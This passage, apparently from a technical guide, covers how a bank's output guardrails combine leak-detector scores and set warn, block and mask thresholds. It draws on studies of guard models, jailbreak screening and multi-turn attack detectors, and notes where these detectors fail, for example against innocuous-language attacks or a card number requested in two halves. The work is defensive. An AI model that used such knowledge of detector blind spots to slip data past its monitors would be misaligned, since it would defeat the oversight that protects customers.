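$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(\pi) + \sum_i \bigl[\text{logit}(p_i) - \text{logit}(\pi)\bigr]$$

Each bracket measures how far a detector's evidence moves the log-odds away from the base rate. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, which is easier to follow by hand. Before any detector runs, the odds of a leak are 1 to 199. The first detector's score of 0.3 multiplies these odds by 85, and the other two scores, 0.4 and 0.2, multiply them by 133 and 50. Together they bring the odds to about 2,800 to 1, or a probability of 0.9996.

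The base rate is easy to forget, but without it the same three scores would combine to 0.07, which is lower than any of them. This is because every score below 0.5 would count as evidence against a leak.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains when a group is justified in merging its members' probabilities by multiplying them. If the members have the same information but interpret it differently, a geometric average is defensible. For a yes-or-no question, that means averaging the log-odds, which gives 0.29 in the bank's case. If the members share only a starting point and each has private evidence, the group should multiply. For example, if several climate experts start from a low probability and each reaches 0.9 on separate evidence, the group's probability should be higher than 0.9. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* similarly argues that when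 two doctors each interpret a different test of the same patient, taking the mean of their forecasts can waste information.

Independence here means that among real leaks, knowing one detector's score doesn't help predict another's, and that the same is true among harmless responses. Detectors that score the same text rarely meet this condition. If the bank installed one detector twice by mistake, naive Bayes would combine two identical scores of 0.4 into 0.99.

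### How much detectors overlap

With enough labelled leaks, the bank can measure the overlap. It multiplies two detectors' miss rates and compares the result with the share of leaks that both miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this for checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked:

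| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

If the bank's 500 daily leaks behaved like this, a guard model alone would miss about 52. Adding a second guard model would reduce that to 26. Adding pattern rules instead would reduce it to about 6, even though the rules are slightly less accurate on their own.

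A detector's accuracy by itself is a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination. When Yang added a pack for cloud systems to the pattern rules, the rules missed 20% fewer cases, but the pack caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the cases by itself. Yet for each group of three models, it caught two or three cases that the group had failed to stop, if cases sent to a human are counted as not stopped.

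Some of the language models' overlap arises because certain cases are hard for all of them. Yang estimates that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks. On cases from an unfamiliar domain, where the pattern rules missed more than half, the rules and the model were much further from independent.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

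*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a guard for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that combines two less similar detectors. The guard screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One detector is a probe, which reads the model's internal states as PGuard's classifiers do, and the other is a separate language model that reads the conversation. In tests on attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a language model were less correlated than the scores of two language models, and pairing the probe with a language model stopped more attacks. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

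In the production version, the second detector runs only if the probe's score is high enough. The guard then adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times the second detector's. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average and can't exceed the higher of the two scores. The combined score needn't be a calibrated probability, because in the tests the researchers set thresholds by how often a guard flagged ordinary conversations.

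### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression learns from labelled responses how much each detector should count:

$$\text{logit}(p) = b + \sum_i a_i\,\text{logit}(p_i)$$

This is Platt scaling with several inputs. Naive Bayes is the special case in which every weight $a_i$ is 1 and $b$ is 10.6 for three detectors at the bank's base rate. If one detector's score contains all the information in the others, the best fit gives it a weight of 1 and sets the other weights and $b$ to zero. If the detectors' information partly overlaps, the best fit is somewhere between these two cases.

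The result is sensitive to these weights. Suppose $b$ is set so that three scores equal to the base rate still give the base rate. The bank's case then comes to 0.50 if every detector has a weight of 0.4, and to 0.79, just short of a block, if every weight is 0.5. To estimate the weights precisely, the bank needs many labelled leaks, but a random sample of 10,000 responses contains only about 50 leaks. The bank can add known leaks to the sample, but it must then adjust $b$ to the real base rate.

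Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, compared fitted weights with the Core Rule Set's points. They used its rules for SQL injection and trained several models, including logistic regression, on 20,000 attacks and 20,000 harmless queries. These are the shares of attacks caught in a separate test, with thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless queries:

| Rules enabled | Fixed points | Logistic regression |
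|---|---|---|
| Paranoia level 1 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| Up to level 2 | 75.45% | 99.34% |
| Up to level 4 | 68.55% | 99.35% |

With fixed points, the extra rules did harm because they also matched harmless queries and forced the threshold up. Logistic regression could give such rules less weight. One version gave 18 rules a weight of zero, and some rules got negative weights, so a match counted as a sign of a harmless query. The training and test queries came from the same collection, and half were attacks, so the bank should expect a smaller gain on traffic that changes over time.

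### Rules that bypass the score

Scano and colleagues left eight of the 60 SQL injection rules out of the models because those rules matched nothing in the training data. A detector for private keys, the secret codes that let a system prove its identity, could also match nothing at the bank, because such leaks may be so rare that the labelled sample contains none. A leak would still be disastrous, so guardrails also need hard rules, which act on one finding whatever the combined score is.

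A valid private key is a good candidate for a hard rule. It usually starts with a standard header, and software can check that the characters after the header form a key, so a help page that shows only the header won't trigger the rule. No customer is entitled to the bank's private keys, so the reader's identity doesn't matter. A card number may belong to the reader, so a hard rule for card numbers makes sense only after an identity check.

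No other detector can overrule a hard rule, so each of its false positives is also a false positive for the whole guardrail. If a guardrail checks 100,000 harmless responses a day, ten hard rules that each wrongly act on 1 in 10,000 of them, with no overlap, would add about 100 false positives a day.

### Harmless details that identify someone together

Many people share a town, an employer or a salary, so none of these details alone would justify a hard rule, but all three together may match only one person.

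Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, scores such combinations across a conversation. Each type of data has a weight:

| Type of data | Weight |
|---|---|
| Social security number, card number | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | 0.90 |
| Medical condition | 0.85 |
| Email address | 0.80 |
| Phone number | 0.75 |
| Name, salary | 0.60 |
| Location, IP address | 0.50 |
| Organisation | 0.30 |

A type counts for more if other types have also appeared:

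$$\text{score} = \sum_v w(v)\,\bigl(1 + \alpha \cdot \deg(v)\bigr)$$

Here $w(v)$ is the weight of type $v$, $\deg(v)$ is the number of other types seen so far, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. With $n$ types in the conversation, the score is simply the sum of their weights multiplied by $1 + 0.3(n-1)$. Four successive messages might produce these scores:

| New detail | Sum of weights | Multiplier | Score |
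|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Employer | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| Salary | 1.40 | 1.6 | 2.24 |
| Medical condition | 2.25 | 1.9 | 4.28 |

In the main test, CAMP acts when the score reaches 2.0, so the salary triggers it. CAMP then replaces the real details throughout the conversation history with invented ones before sending the history to the language model. A social security number alone scores 1.00, below the lowest threshold tested (1.5), so CAMP also has rules that always remove social security, card and bank account numbers.

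The evidence for CAMP is thin. Panjwani tested it on four synthetic conversations of seven to ten turns, all written to contain risky combinations, so the test can't show how often CAMP acts unnecessarily. The published scores also don't fully follow from the formula. The five data types listed for the healthcare conversation should give 8.03, but the published score is 6.82.

False positives could be a serious problem at the bank. A customer's name, a town and the bank's name score 2.24, so many ordinary conversations would reach the threshold. The formula also doesn't account for whether the town and the salary belong to the same person. An output guardrail should keep a separate score for each person mentioned and exclude from the score any information the reader is entitled to see.

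CAMP was built for text sent to a model, where later requests can include a rewritten history. An output guardrail can't rewrite responses that customers have already read, so it would have to mask or withhold the detail that completes the combination.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, accumulates risk over turns to detect attacks in users' messages. An average over turns can never exceed the highest turn, so four suspicious messages with scores of 0.5 look no worse than one. Corll starts from the highest score instead and adds to it:

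$$\text{score} = \text{peak} + 0.45 \times \text{share of turns with a match} + 0.15 \times (\text{categories} - 1)$$

The method also adds bonuses for steadily rising scores and for repeated attempts, and caps the total at 1. Four turns at 0.5 in one category score 0.95, above the block threshold of 0.7. A four-turn conversation with a single turn at 0.3 scores 0.41. On 10,654 conversations, the method caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. However, most of those attacks were assembled from suspicious phrases, and the method caught none of the attacks in two further sets that used innocuous language.

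Adding up scores can't help if the detectors find nothing in any single turn, as when Daniel asks for a card number in two halves. The guardrail has to join the recent responses and run the card-number pattern on the combined text.

### Counting severity once

To include the cost of a leak as well as its probability, the bank can calculate an expected loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k p_k c_k$$

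The expected loss is $\sum_k p_k c_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of leak $k$ and $c_k$ is its cost. The sum is over possible leaks, not detectors. Suppose the score of 0.3 is for a first name that would cost the bank £10, 0.4 is for an address that would cost £200, and 0.2 is for a password that would cost £20,000. The expected loss is then £3 + £80 + £4,000 = £4,083. Almost all of it comes from the password, which you can't tell from the noisy-OR score of 0.66. If the total cost of several leaks is the sum of their individual costs, the formula is correct even when the leaks tend to occur together.

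If all three detectors score the same password using the same evidence, the bank should combine their scores before multiplying by the cost. If it uses the highest score, the expected loss is 0.4 × £20,000, or £8,000. Multiplying each score by the cost and adding the results would give £18,000, because this counts one possible loss three times.

Severity can also be counted twice if a detector's score already includes it. In the earlier example, a first name with a severity of 0.2 and a possible password with a severity of 0.8 both came to 0.16 when multiplied by their probabilities. If a detector reports this product as its risk score and the guardrail multiplies it by severity again, the name gets 0.032 and the password 0.128, so the password wrongly appears four times as risky. The Core Rule Set's points and CAMP's weights also include a judgement of severity, so the bank shouldn't multiply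 them by severity either.

If the score already includes severity, a lower threshold for severe leaks counts severity twice. The bank can either include severity in the score and use one threshold for all leaks, or keep the score as a probability and set a separate threshold for each kind of leak.

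## Setting the warn and block thresholds

Once the guardrail has a calibrated leak probability, the right thresholds depend on what each possible mistake costs.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a leak that reaches the reader costs the bank $L$, and blocking a harmless response costs $F$, because the customer has to ask again or phone. The middle action, such as holding the response for an employee, costs $r$ each time. If the response does contain a leak, the middle action averts a share $e$ of the harm. With $L$ = £100, $F$ = £10, $r$ = £1 and $e$ = 0.9, the expected costs for a response with leak probability $p$ are:

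| Action | Expected cost | *p* = 0.005 | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $pL$ | **£0.50** | £5.00 | £62.00 |
| Middle action | $r + p(1-e)L$ | £1.05 | **£1.50** | £7.20 |
| Block | $(1-p)F$ | £9.95 | £9.50 | **£3.80** |

The guardrail should take the cheapest action, shown in bold. The middle action beats releasing once the harm it averts, $peL$, exceeds its own cost $r$. That gives the warn threshold. Setting the costs of the middle action and of blocking equal gives the block threshold:

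$$p_{\text{warn}} = \frac{r}{eL} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{block}} = \frac{F - r}{F + (1-e)L}$$

For the bank, the warn and block thresholds are 0.011 and 0.45. If it had no middle action, it would need only one threshold, $F/(F+L)$, or 0.091. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) uses the same formula to filter documents before a language model reads them, written as $1/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two harms.

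The thresholds of 0.30 and 0.80 in the earlier examples would suit only a bank that considered a wrong block worse than a leak. With $e$ at 0.9, they imply that a wrong block costs 1.75 times as much as a leak and that a review costs 27% as much as a leak. At the costs above, the guardrail would block Daniel's response, which scored 0.62, instead of holding it for an employee.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied an early form of the middle action. It derived the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify a case. Under this rule, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) explains, the system declines whenever the expected cost of its best guess exceeds a fixed cost of declining. Chow's model has no term for harm that remains after the system declines, which corresponds to $e$ = 1 and would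 give the bank thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90. If reviewers miss one leak in ten, the warn threshold barely changes but the block threshold halves, because some leaks held for review still get through.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Similarly, the bank should hold a response that has a 98% chance of being harmless.

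Elkan also warns against measuring costs in one table from different baselines. The formulas above assign no cost to blocking a real leak, although the customer goes without an answer then too. To correct for this, the bank can define $L$ as the cost of a leak minus the cost of a block. If the leak costs £100, $L$ is £90 and the thresholds become 0.012 and 0.47. The correction is small here but would matter if a leak cost little more than a block.

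### When a middle action is worth having

If a review costs £9, perhaps because customers wait an hour for it, the warn threshold rises to 0.10 and the block threshold falls to 0.05. The warn band has disappeared. A response with a probability of 0.07 is past the block threshold but hasn't reached the warn threshold, and the cheapest action for it is in fact to release it. The bank should then go back to the single threshold of 0.091. In general, the band exists only if

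$$r < \frac{eLF}{L+F}$$

which is £8.18 for the bank. A guardrail might therefore need a warn band during office hours and a single threshold at night, when reviews are slow.

The formulas also assume that the reviewer never withholds a harmless response. If this happens to a share $f$ of the harmless responses, the middle action costs an extra $(1-p)fF$, and the thresholds become

$$p_{\text{warn}} = \frac{r + fF}{eL + fF} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{block}} = \frac{(1-f)F - r}{(1-f)F + (1-e)L}$$

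Measurements of $e$ and $f$ are rare, but *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports counts from which both can be calculated. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, here the probability that a user's prompt is harmful. The guardrail blocked prompts that scored 0.90 or more and sent those below 0.30 straight to a small language model. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, Jev scored that too, and the guardrail withheld the answer if it scored 0.50 or more.

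This second check stopped 7 of 36 answers to prompts labelled harmful and 6 of 43 answers to harmless prompts, so $e$ was about 0.19 and $f$ about 0.14. With those values and the bank's other costs, the warn band would run only from 0.067 to 0.097 even if the check were free. At £1 per check there would be no warn band. The true $e$ was probably somewhat higher, because some answers to harmful prompts are safe (6 of 40 in a sample from the unfiltered model).

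The original settings also did worse than a single threshold. At the same refusal rate of 4% for harmless prompts, the model answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts with the band from 0.30 to 0.90, but 4.6% with a single threshold of 0.765. After Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned all the thresholds together, the version with a band did slightly better, at 3.9%. This small gain may not be real, since they chose and tested the thresholds on the same prompts. When they instead tuned on 60% of the prompts with a refusal limit of 10%, the best "band" used no review. On the remaining 40%, both versions refused 14% of the harmless prompts.

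An employee who can look up the customer's records should do much better than a second check by the same model. Before relying on a warn band, the bank should still measure $e$ by adding known leaks to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

### A day's traffic at different thresholds

Suppose the bank's detector catches 95% of leaks at a threshold where it flags 1% of harmless responses. Each day it catches 475 leaks, misses 25 and raises 995 false alarms. About a third of its alarms (475 of 1,470) are real.

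Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more leaks through. How many more leaks get through for each false alarm avoided depends on how well the detector separates leaks from harmless responses. The table shows results for an invented detector whose raw scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and whose calibrated scores are correct. The last column uses a cost of £100 for each missed leak and £10 for each false alarm.

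| Threshold | Leaks caught | Leaks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 | 495 | 5 | 4,975 | 9% | £50,300 |
| 0.019 | 475 | 25 | 995 | 32% | £12,500 |
| 0.091 | 446 | 54 | 307 | 59% | £8,500 |
| 0.29 | 405 | 95 | 100 | 80% | £10,500 |

The cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.091, which matches the formula. Catching the last few leaks causes many more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.019 to 0.0013 stops 20 more leaks but causes 3,980 more false alarms, or about 200 per additional leak stopped.

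With the warn threshold at 0.011 and the block threshold at 0.45, the same detector would block about 380 leaks and 54 harmless responses. It would send nearly 1,500 responses a day to employees, 102 of them leaks. The total cost would be £4,900, so a good middle action costs over 40% less than the best single threshold. However, employees would have to read about 14 harmless responses for every leak.

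A cost-based threshold is useful only if some scores fall above it and others below. In 12 of Kumar and Sahaym's 26 test conditions, their cost-based rule changed no decisions. Most scores were so close to 0 or 1 that any reasonable threshold would have selected the same documents.

### Budgets instead of costs

Many banks couldn't say whether a leaked address costs £100 or £10,000. They may find it easier to set a budget, such as 500 reviews a day or at most 1% of harmless responses flagged. Franc and colleagues compare Chow's cost model with two kinds of budget. One accepts as many cases as possible while limiting the expected cost of errors among them. The other fixes the share of cases the system must accept and minimises errors among them. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same type of rule, which ranks cases by expected cost and declines those above a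 threshold.

A limit on reviews can be treated as a higher cost per review. Suppose the bank's employees can review only 500 responses a day instead of nearly 1,500. For the invented detector, the cheapest way to stay within that limit is to calculate the thresholds as if each review cost £4, which gives a warn threshold of 0.044 and a block threshold of 0.30. The warn band narrows at both ends, so the bank releases some responses it would have held and blocks others.

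The number of false alarms the bank accepts to stop one more leak can also show that its false-alarm budget is unreasonable. If the bank has no action between allowing and blocking, and flags 1% of harmless responses, its threshold is 0.019, where it accepts about 51 false alarms to stop one more leak. If it considers a leak only as bad as ten false alarms, it should choose a smaller budget.

### Limiting false positives

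To keep within a false-positive budget, the bank can score a sample of harmless responses and put the threshold near the top of their scores. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this with a guarantee. Given $n$ harmless calibration responses with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the conformal p-value of a new response $x$ with score $s(x)$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

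If 9 of 1,999 harmless responses score at least as high as a new response, the new response's p-value is 10/2,000, or 0.005. A small p-value means that few harmless responses score this high. It is not the probability that the response is harmless.

If the guardrail acts whenever the p-value is at most $\alpha$, then

$$\Pr\bigl(p(X) \le \alpha \mid \text{harmless}\bigr) \le \alpha$$

A new harmless response is equally likely to take any place when ranked by score with the $n$ harmless calibration responses, so its chance of landing in the top 1% is at most 1%. Tied scores only make the p-value larger, so this limit still holds. The scores needn't be calibrated probabilities, but the scorer must be fixed before calibration, and the new harmless response must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. A change in what customers ask can break this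 assumption.

The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration samples. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on emails with a target false-positive rate of 1%. With 100 calibration emails, the rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some samples would have exceeded the target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. The paper recommends using at least 1,000 harmless examples.

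ConformalGuard uses several cut-offs to assign actions. Applied to the bank's 99,500 harmless responses a day, its tiers would allow:

| p-value | Action | Harmless responses in this tier or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Release | No limit |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | Review by an analyst | Up to 9,950 |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | Review by a specialist | Up to 995 |
| 0.005 or less | Automatic block that staff can reverse | Up to 498 |

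These tiers would swamp the bank's reviewers. It would need to start reviewing at a p-value of about 0.01, not 0.10.

Bista and colleagues compared three scorers on 7,991 test emails, about half of them phishing or spam. One was BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task. The others were the general models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they prompted to return a probability of phishing. The ordinary thresholds came from a separate validation set. All thresholds aimed for 1% false positives:

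| Scorer | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Ordinary threshold: recall | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

Claude and GPT-4o returned round scores such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. A threshold can only separate one of these values from the next, so an operator has about ten settings to choose from. For GPT-4o, one setting gave 0.1% false positives and the next gave 1.5%. With a target of 1%, the conformal method was limited to the 0.1% setting, which missed more than a third of the attacks that the 1.5% setting caught. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression didn't help with either model, because they can't separate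 emails that have the same score.

Averaging three runs at a nonzero temperature gave GPT-4o more distinct scores and raised its recall, but tripled the cost. Another remedy is to break ties at random, as Franc and colleagues' optimal rule does for cases exactly on the threshold. Random tie-breaking raised GPT-4o's recall to 80%, but 17% of its decisions then depended on the random draw. A bank would find it hard to explain why it released a response once and blocked the same response the next time.

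This comparison probably makes the conformal method look better than it is. If 4% of legitimate emails really scored above Claude's ordinary threshold, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should have too, but the target allowed only 17. Chance can hardly explain that gap. More likely, many emails shared the score chosen as the threshold, and the rule flagged all of them. Raising the threshold to the next score would have avoided this without conformal prediction. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't improve the ranking of emails, and that a raw threshold chosen with the test labels could match it exactly.

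The guarantee weakened, as expected, when the legitimate emails changed. When BERT was calibrated on emails from the company Enron and tested on legitimate emails from another collection, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target. None of these tests used language model responses, so they are better evidence for the method than for any particular figure for leaks.

### Limiting missed leaks

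A false-positive guarantee doesn't protect against missed leaks. GPT-4o missed 44% of the phishing and spam while staying well within its false-positive limit, and a guardrail that released everything would have no false positives.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, instead limit the false omission rate, the share of bad cases among those the system lets through. They use a method called Learn Then Test, which checks candidate thresholds in an order fixed in advance. For each threshold, it counts the calibration cases that would be let through, $N$, and the bad ones among them, $K$. It then calculates how likely it would be to see $K$ or fewer bad cases if the true rate were exactly the budget $\alpha$:

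$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \binom{N}{k} \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

The threshold passes if this probability is at most $\delta$, here 10%. The method stops at the first failure and uses the most permissive threshold that has passed. If the calibration cases are independent draws from the same traffic the system will face, the chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds the budget is at most 10%.

Messoudi and Mansar compared Learn Then Test with two simpler rules on six datasets, covering moderation, attacks on language models, unsafe agent behaviour and document relevance. The naive rule treats the scores as probabilities, so for a budget of 5% it lets through everything below 0.05. It exceeded the budget on test data in 42% of the cases where the rate could be measured. The second rule considers the thresholds that meet the budget on calibration data and chooses the one with the fewest false positives.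 It exceeded the budget on test data in 52% of cases, though usually only slightly. Learn Then Test exceeded it in 8%, but found no acceptable threshold in 129 of 282 attempts. With a budget of 5%, it found one in only 10 of 47 attempts.

Trusting the scores can also make the threshold too strict. On one set of prompts with a budget of 15%, the naive rule for Jev let through 69% of the harmless prompts, and only 3.3% of everything it let through was harmful. Learn Then Test let through 97% of the harmless prompts and stayed within the budget, at 12.8%.

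Choosing a threshold that meets the budget on calibration data often fails, partly because the false omission rate can fall again as the threshold rises. Suppose the budget is 10%, and one of the first ten responses let through is a leak. If the next is also a leak, the rate rises to 18%, but nine harmless responses after that bring it back to 10%. A rule that searches for the highest acceptable threshold tends to pick a point like this, where the rate is low by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which a published rule of this type violates its target. The paper's correction starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and allows only a limited search above it.

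The false omission rate is an awkward target for the bank because leaks are so rare. If the bank released everything, only 0.5% of the released responses would contain leaks, so a budget of 5% would permit a guardrail that did nothing. A budget of 0.05% would allow about 49 missed leaks a day. Even if the calibration sample contained no missed leaks at all, the bank would need at least

$$\frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} = \frac{\ln 0.10}{\ln 0.9995} \approx 4{,}605$$

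labelled responses below the threshold to certify that budget. The limit also says little about recall if the number of leaks changes. On a day with only 50 leaks, a guardrail could miss nearly all of them and remain within 0.05%.

The most direct protection is a limit on the missed-leak rate, the share of real leaks that the guardrail releases. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* describes such a limit for guard models that answer only BLOCK or ALLOW. These models give no score to set a threshold on, so the researchers vary the guard's instructions instead. In the simpler of their two methods, a program writes 20 versions of the prompt and tests each one on labelled examples it hasn't seen. The method uses the number of violations each prompt missed to calculate an upper confidence bound on its true miss rate, adjusted for having tried 20 prompts. It discards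 the prompts whose bound exceeds the limit and, from the rest, picks the one that lets through the most harmless text.

In a test on responses that disclosed private information, the limit on missed violations was 30%. The chosen prompt missed 15%, compared with 52% for the original prompt, and let through 97% of the harmless responses. A 30% limit would still allow the bank to miss 150 leaks a day. With a 10% limit, tested only on attacks in the input, the simpler method found an acceptable prompt in one of four settings. The second method, which rewrites prompts in response to the test results, found one in all four.

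If a detector produces scores, the bank can get a similar guarantee by calibrating the conformal method on leaks instead. With 99 labelled leaks and a threshold set at the fifth-lowest of their scores, a new leak has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold. This assumes that new leaks are exchangeable with the calibration leaks, which fails if an attacker invents a new way to extract data, or if the bank made up its calibration leaks and they are easier to detect than real ones.

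The three guarantees differ in what they limit and in the useless guardrails that would satisfy them:

| Method | What it limits | A useless guardrail that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bista and colleagues | Share of harmless cases acted on | One that releases everything |
| Messoudi and Mansar | Share of bad cases among those let through | At the bank, one that releases everything, if the budget is 0.5% or more |
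| *Risk-certified prompt optimization* | Share of bad cases let through | One that blocks everything |

The bank should therefore set a limit on missed leaks and then choose the threshold with the fewest false positives that stays within that limit. The main difficulty is finding enough examples of leaks. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), which tests fast models as a first check before a slower reviewer, concludes that a 5% limit on misses requires several hundred positive examples or a cautious margin. At the bank's base rate, a random sample would need about 60,000 labelled responses to contain 300 leaks.

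### Separate thresholds by data type, reader and use

A single pair of thresholds treats every leak as equally costly. The previous section assumed costs of £10 for a first name, £200 for an address and £20,000 for a password. With the same values for $F$, $r$ and $e$ as before, the thresholds are:

| Data type | Cost of a leak | Warn threshold | Block threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | £10 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
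| Address | £200 | 0.0056 | 0.30 |
| Password | £20,000 | 0.000056 | 0.0045 |

The score must be the probability of the particular leak the thresholds were set for. If the bank compared its general leak score with the password thresholds, a typical response with a score of 0.005 would be blocked. The detector must also be accurate at very low probabilities, where a calibration error of 0.005 can change whether a response is released or blocked.

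All three warn thresholds correspond to an expected loss of £1.11, so one threshold on expected loss can replace them. A single threshold doesn't work for blocking, because the block thresholds correspond to expected losses of about £8, £60 and £90. They differ because a costlier leak is usually blocked at a lower probability, when the block is more likely to stop a harmless response.

The consequences of wrong decisions are one reason for separate thresholds, and errors in the scores are another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal if the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In one version of the *PGuard* classifiers, the thresholds for responses range from 10% to 99% across risk categories. Three versions built on the same language model use thresholds of 45%, 56% and 91% for the same privacy category. A threshold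 copied from another detector, or even from another version of the same one, may therefore be far too high or too low.

Products already support some of this. LiteLLM lets an operator set a general minimum score, override it for particular data types, choose whether to mask or block each type, and limit the check to inputs or outputs. One sample configuration masks card numbers but blocks medical licence numbers. The minimum scores apply to Presidio's match confidence, so the bank can't simply enter the probabilities from the table above.

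The reader affects both whether something is a leak and how much it costs. Showing a customer's address to an employee who is entitled to see it is not a leak, so it needs no threshold. If the employee is not entitled to see it, the bank may estimate the cost at £20, since the employee is bound by confidentiality. The warn and block thresholds would then be 0.056 and 0.75. $F$ depends on how the text is used. A blocked chat message annoys one customer, but a blocked response in an automated process can stop every later step, which raises $F$. For a copy in a log, $F$ may be close to zero, and the bank can then withhold the text even when a leak is very unlikely.

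With ten data types, three kinds of reader and two uses, the bank would have 60 pairs of thresholds. If it set each pair from its own budget, it would need several hundred leaks per pair, and the false positives would add up across data types. If it sets the thresholds from costs instead, it only has to calibrate the score for each data type. A new reader or use changes $L$, $F$ or $r$, and the bank can calculate the new thresholds from the formulas without more labelled leaks.

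## Masking sensitive spans

Masking a harmless span is usually a less serious mistake than blocking a harmless response, so a guardrail can mask on weaker evidence than it would need to block. However, the words around the mask may still identify the person whose details were masked.

### Finding spans and settling overlaps

Each detector returns a list of spans, each with a type, a start and end position, and often a score. The guardrail first removes from the list any spans the reader is entitled to see, such as their own card number.

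Masking covers only what the detectors find, and they detect some data types much better than others. *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (Asthana, Mahindru and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores for passport numbers of 0.95 for IBM's detector, 0.54 for Amazon Comprehend and 0.33 for Presidio. IBM was testing its own product, but the gap is large enough that the bank should test each data type it cares about.

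Two detectors often mark overlapping text. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* has a rule for each kind of overlap. If two findings cover exactly the same characters, Presidio keeps the one with the higher score. If one finding contains the other, it keeps the longer one, even if its score is lower. If they overlap only in part, it replaces both and puts the labels side by side, so "I'm George Washington Square Park" becomes "I'm <PERSON><LOCATION>".

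The guardrail should apply the threshold for each data type before it resolves overlaps, because the overlap rule keeps the longer finding even if its score is lower. Suppose the text contains "ref 4111 1111 1111 1111". A card pattern matches the sixteen digits with a score of 1.0, and a loose reference-number pattern matches the whole string with a score of 0.3. If the guardrail resolves the overlap first, it keeps only the longer finding. A threshold of 0.5 then removes that finding, and the reader sees the card number.

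Errors in where a span starts or ends are harder to notice. In one of Microsoft's examples, the recogniser finds only "Inigo", so the masked text reads "My name is <NAME> Montoya". The code in Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer API Reference* shows that, by default, Presidio also merges neighbouring spans of the same type if only spaces separate them. This repairs a name split in two, but it also turns two customers in adjacent columns of a plain-text table into one person. A recogniser may also catch a name in one sentence and miss it in the next, so once the guardrail has found "Joan Pike", it should search the whole response for "Pike" and "Ms Pike" too.

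### A lower threshold than for blocking

Suppose an exposed card number costs the bank $L$ = £100, and masking a harmless number costs $m$ = £0.50, because a few customers ask what is missing. Masking averts a share $e$ of the harm, say 0.9, since the rest of the sentence may still give something away. Masking a span is then cheaper than releasing it if the probability of a leak exceeds

$$p_{\text{mask}} = \frac{m}{m + eL}$$

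which is 0.0055. A guardrail that could only block or release had a threshold of 0.091, about 16 times as high.

Masking loses its advantage if a wrong mask does real damage. If the guardrail wrongly hides the account number in payment instructions and the failed payment costs £20, the masking threshold rises to 0.18. Wrongly blocking the whole response would then cost less, at £10.

Traefik's *Content Guard*, the documentation for another gateway, recommends masking names instead of blocking them wherever a false positive would break the interaction. It also notes that Presidio scores every name 0.85, so a threshold can only act on all names or none. To separate likely leaks from harmless names, the bank needs other evidence, such as whether the name belongs to a customer.

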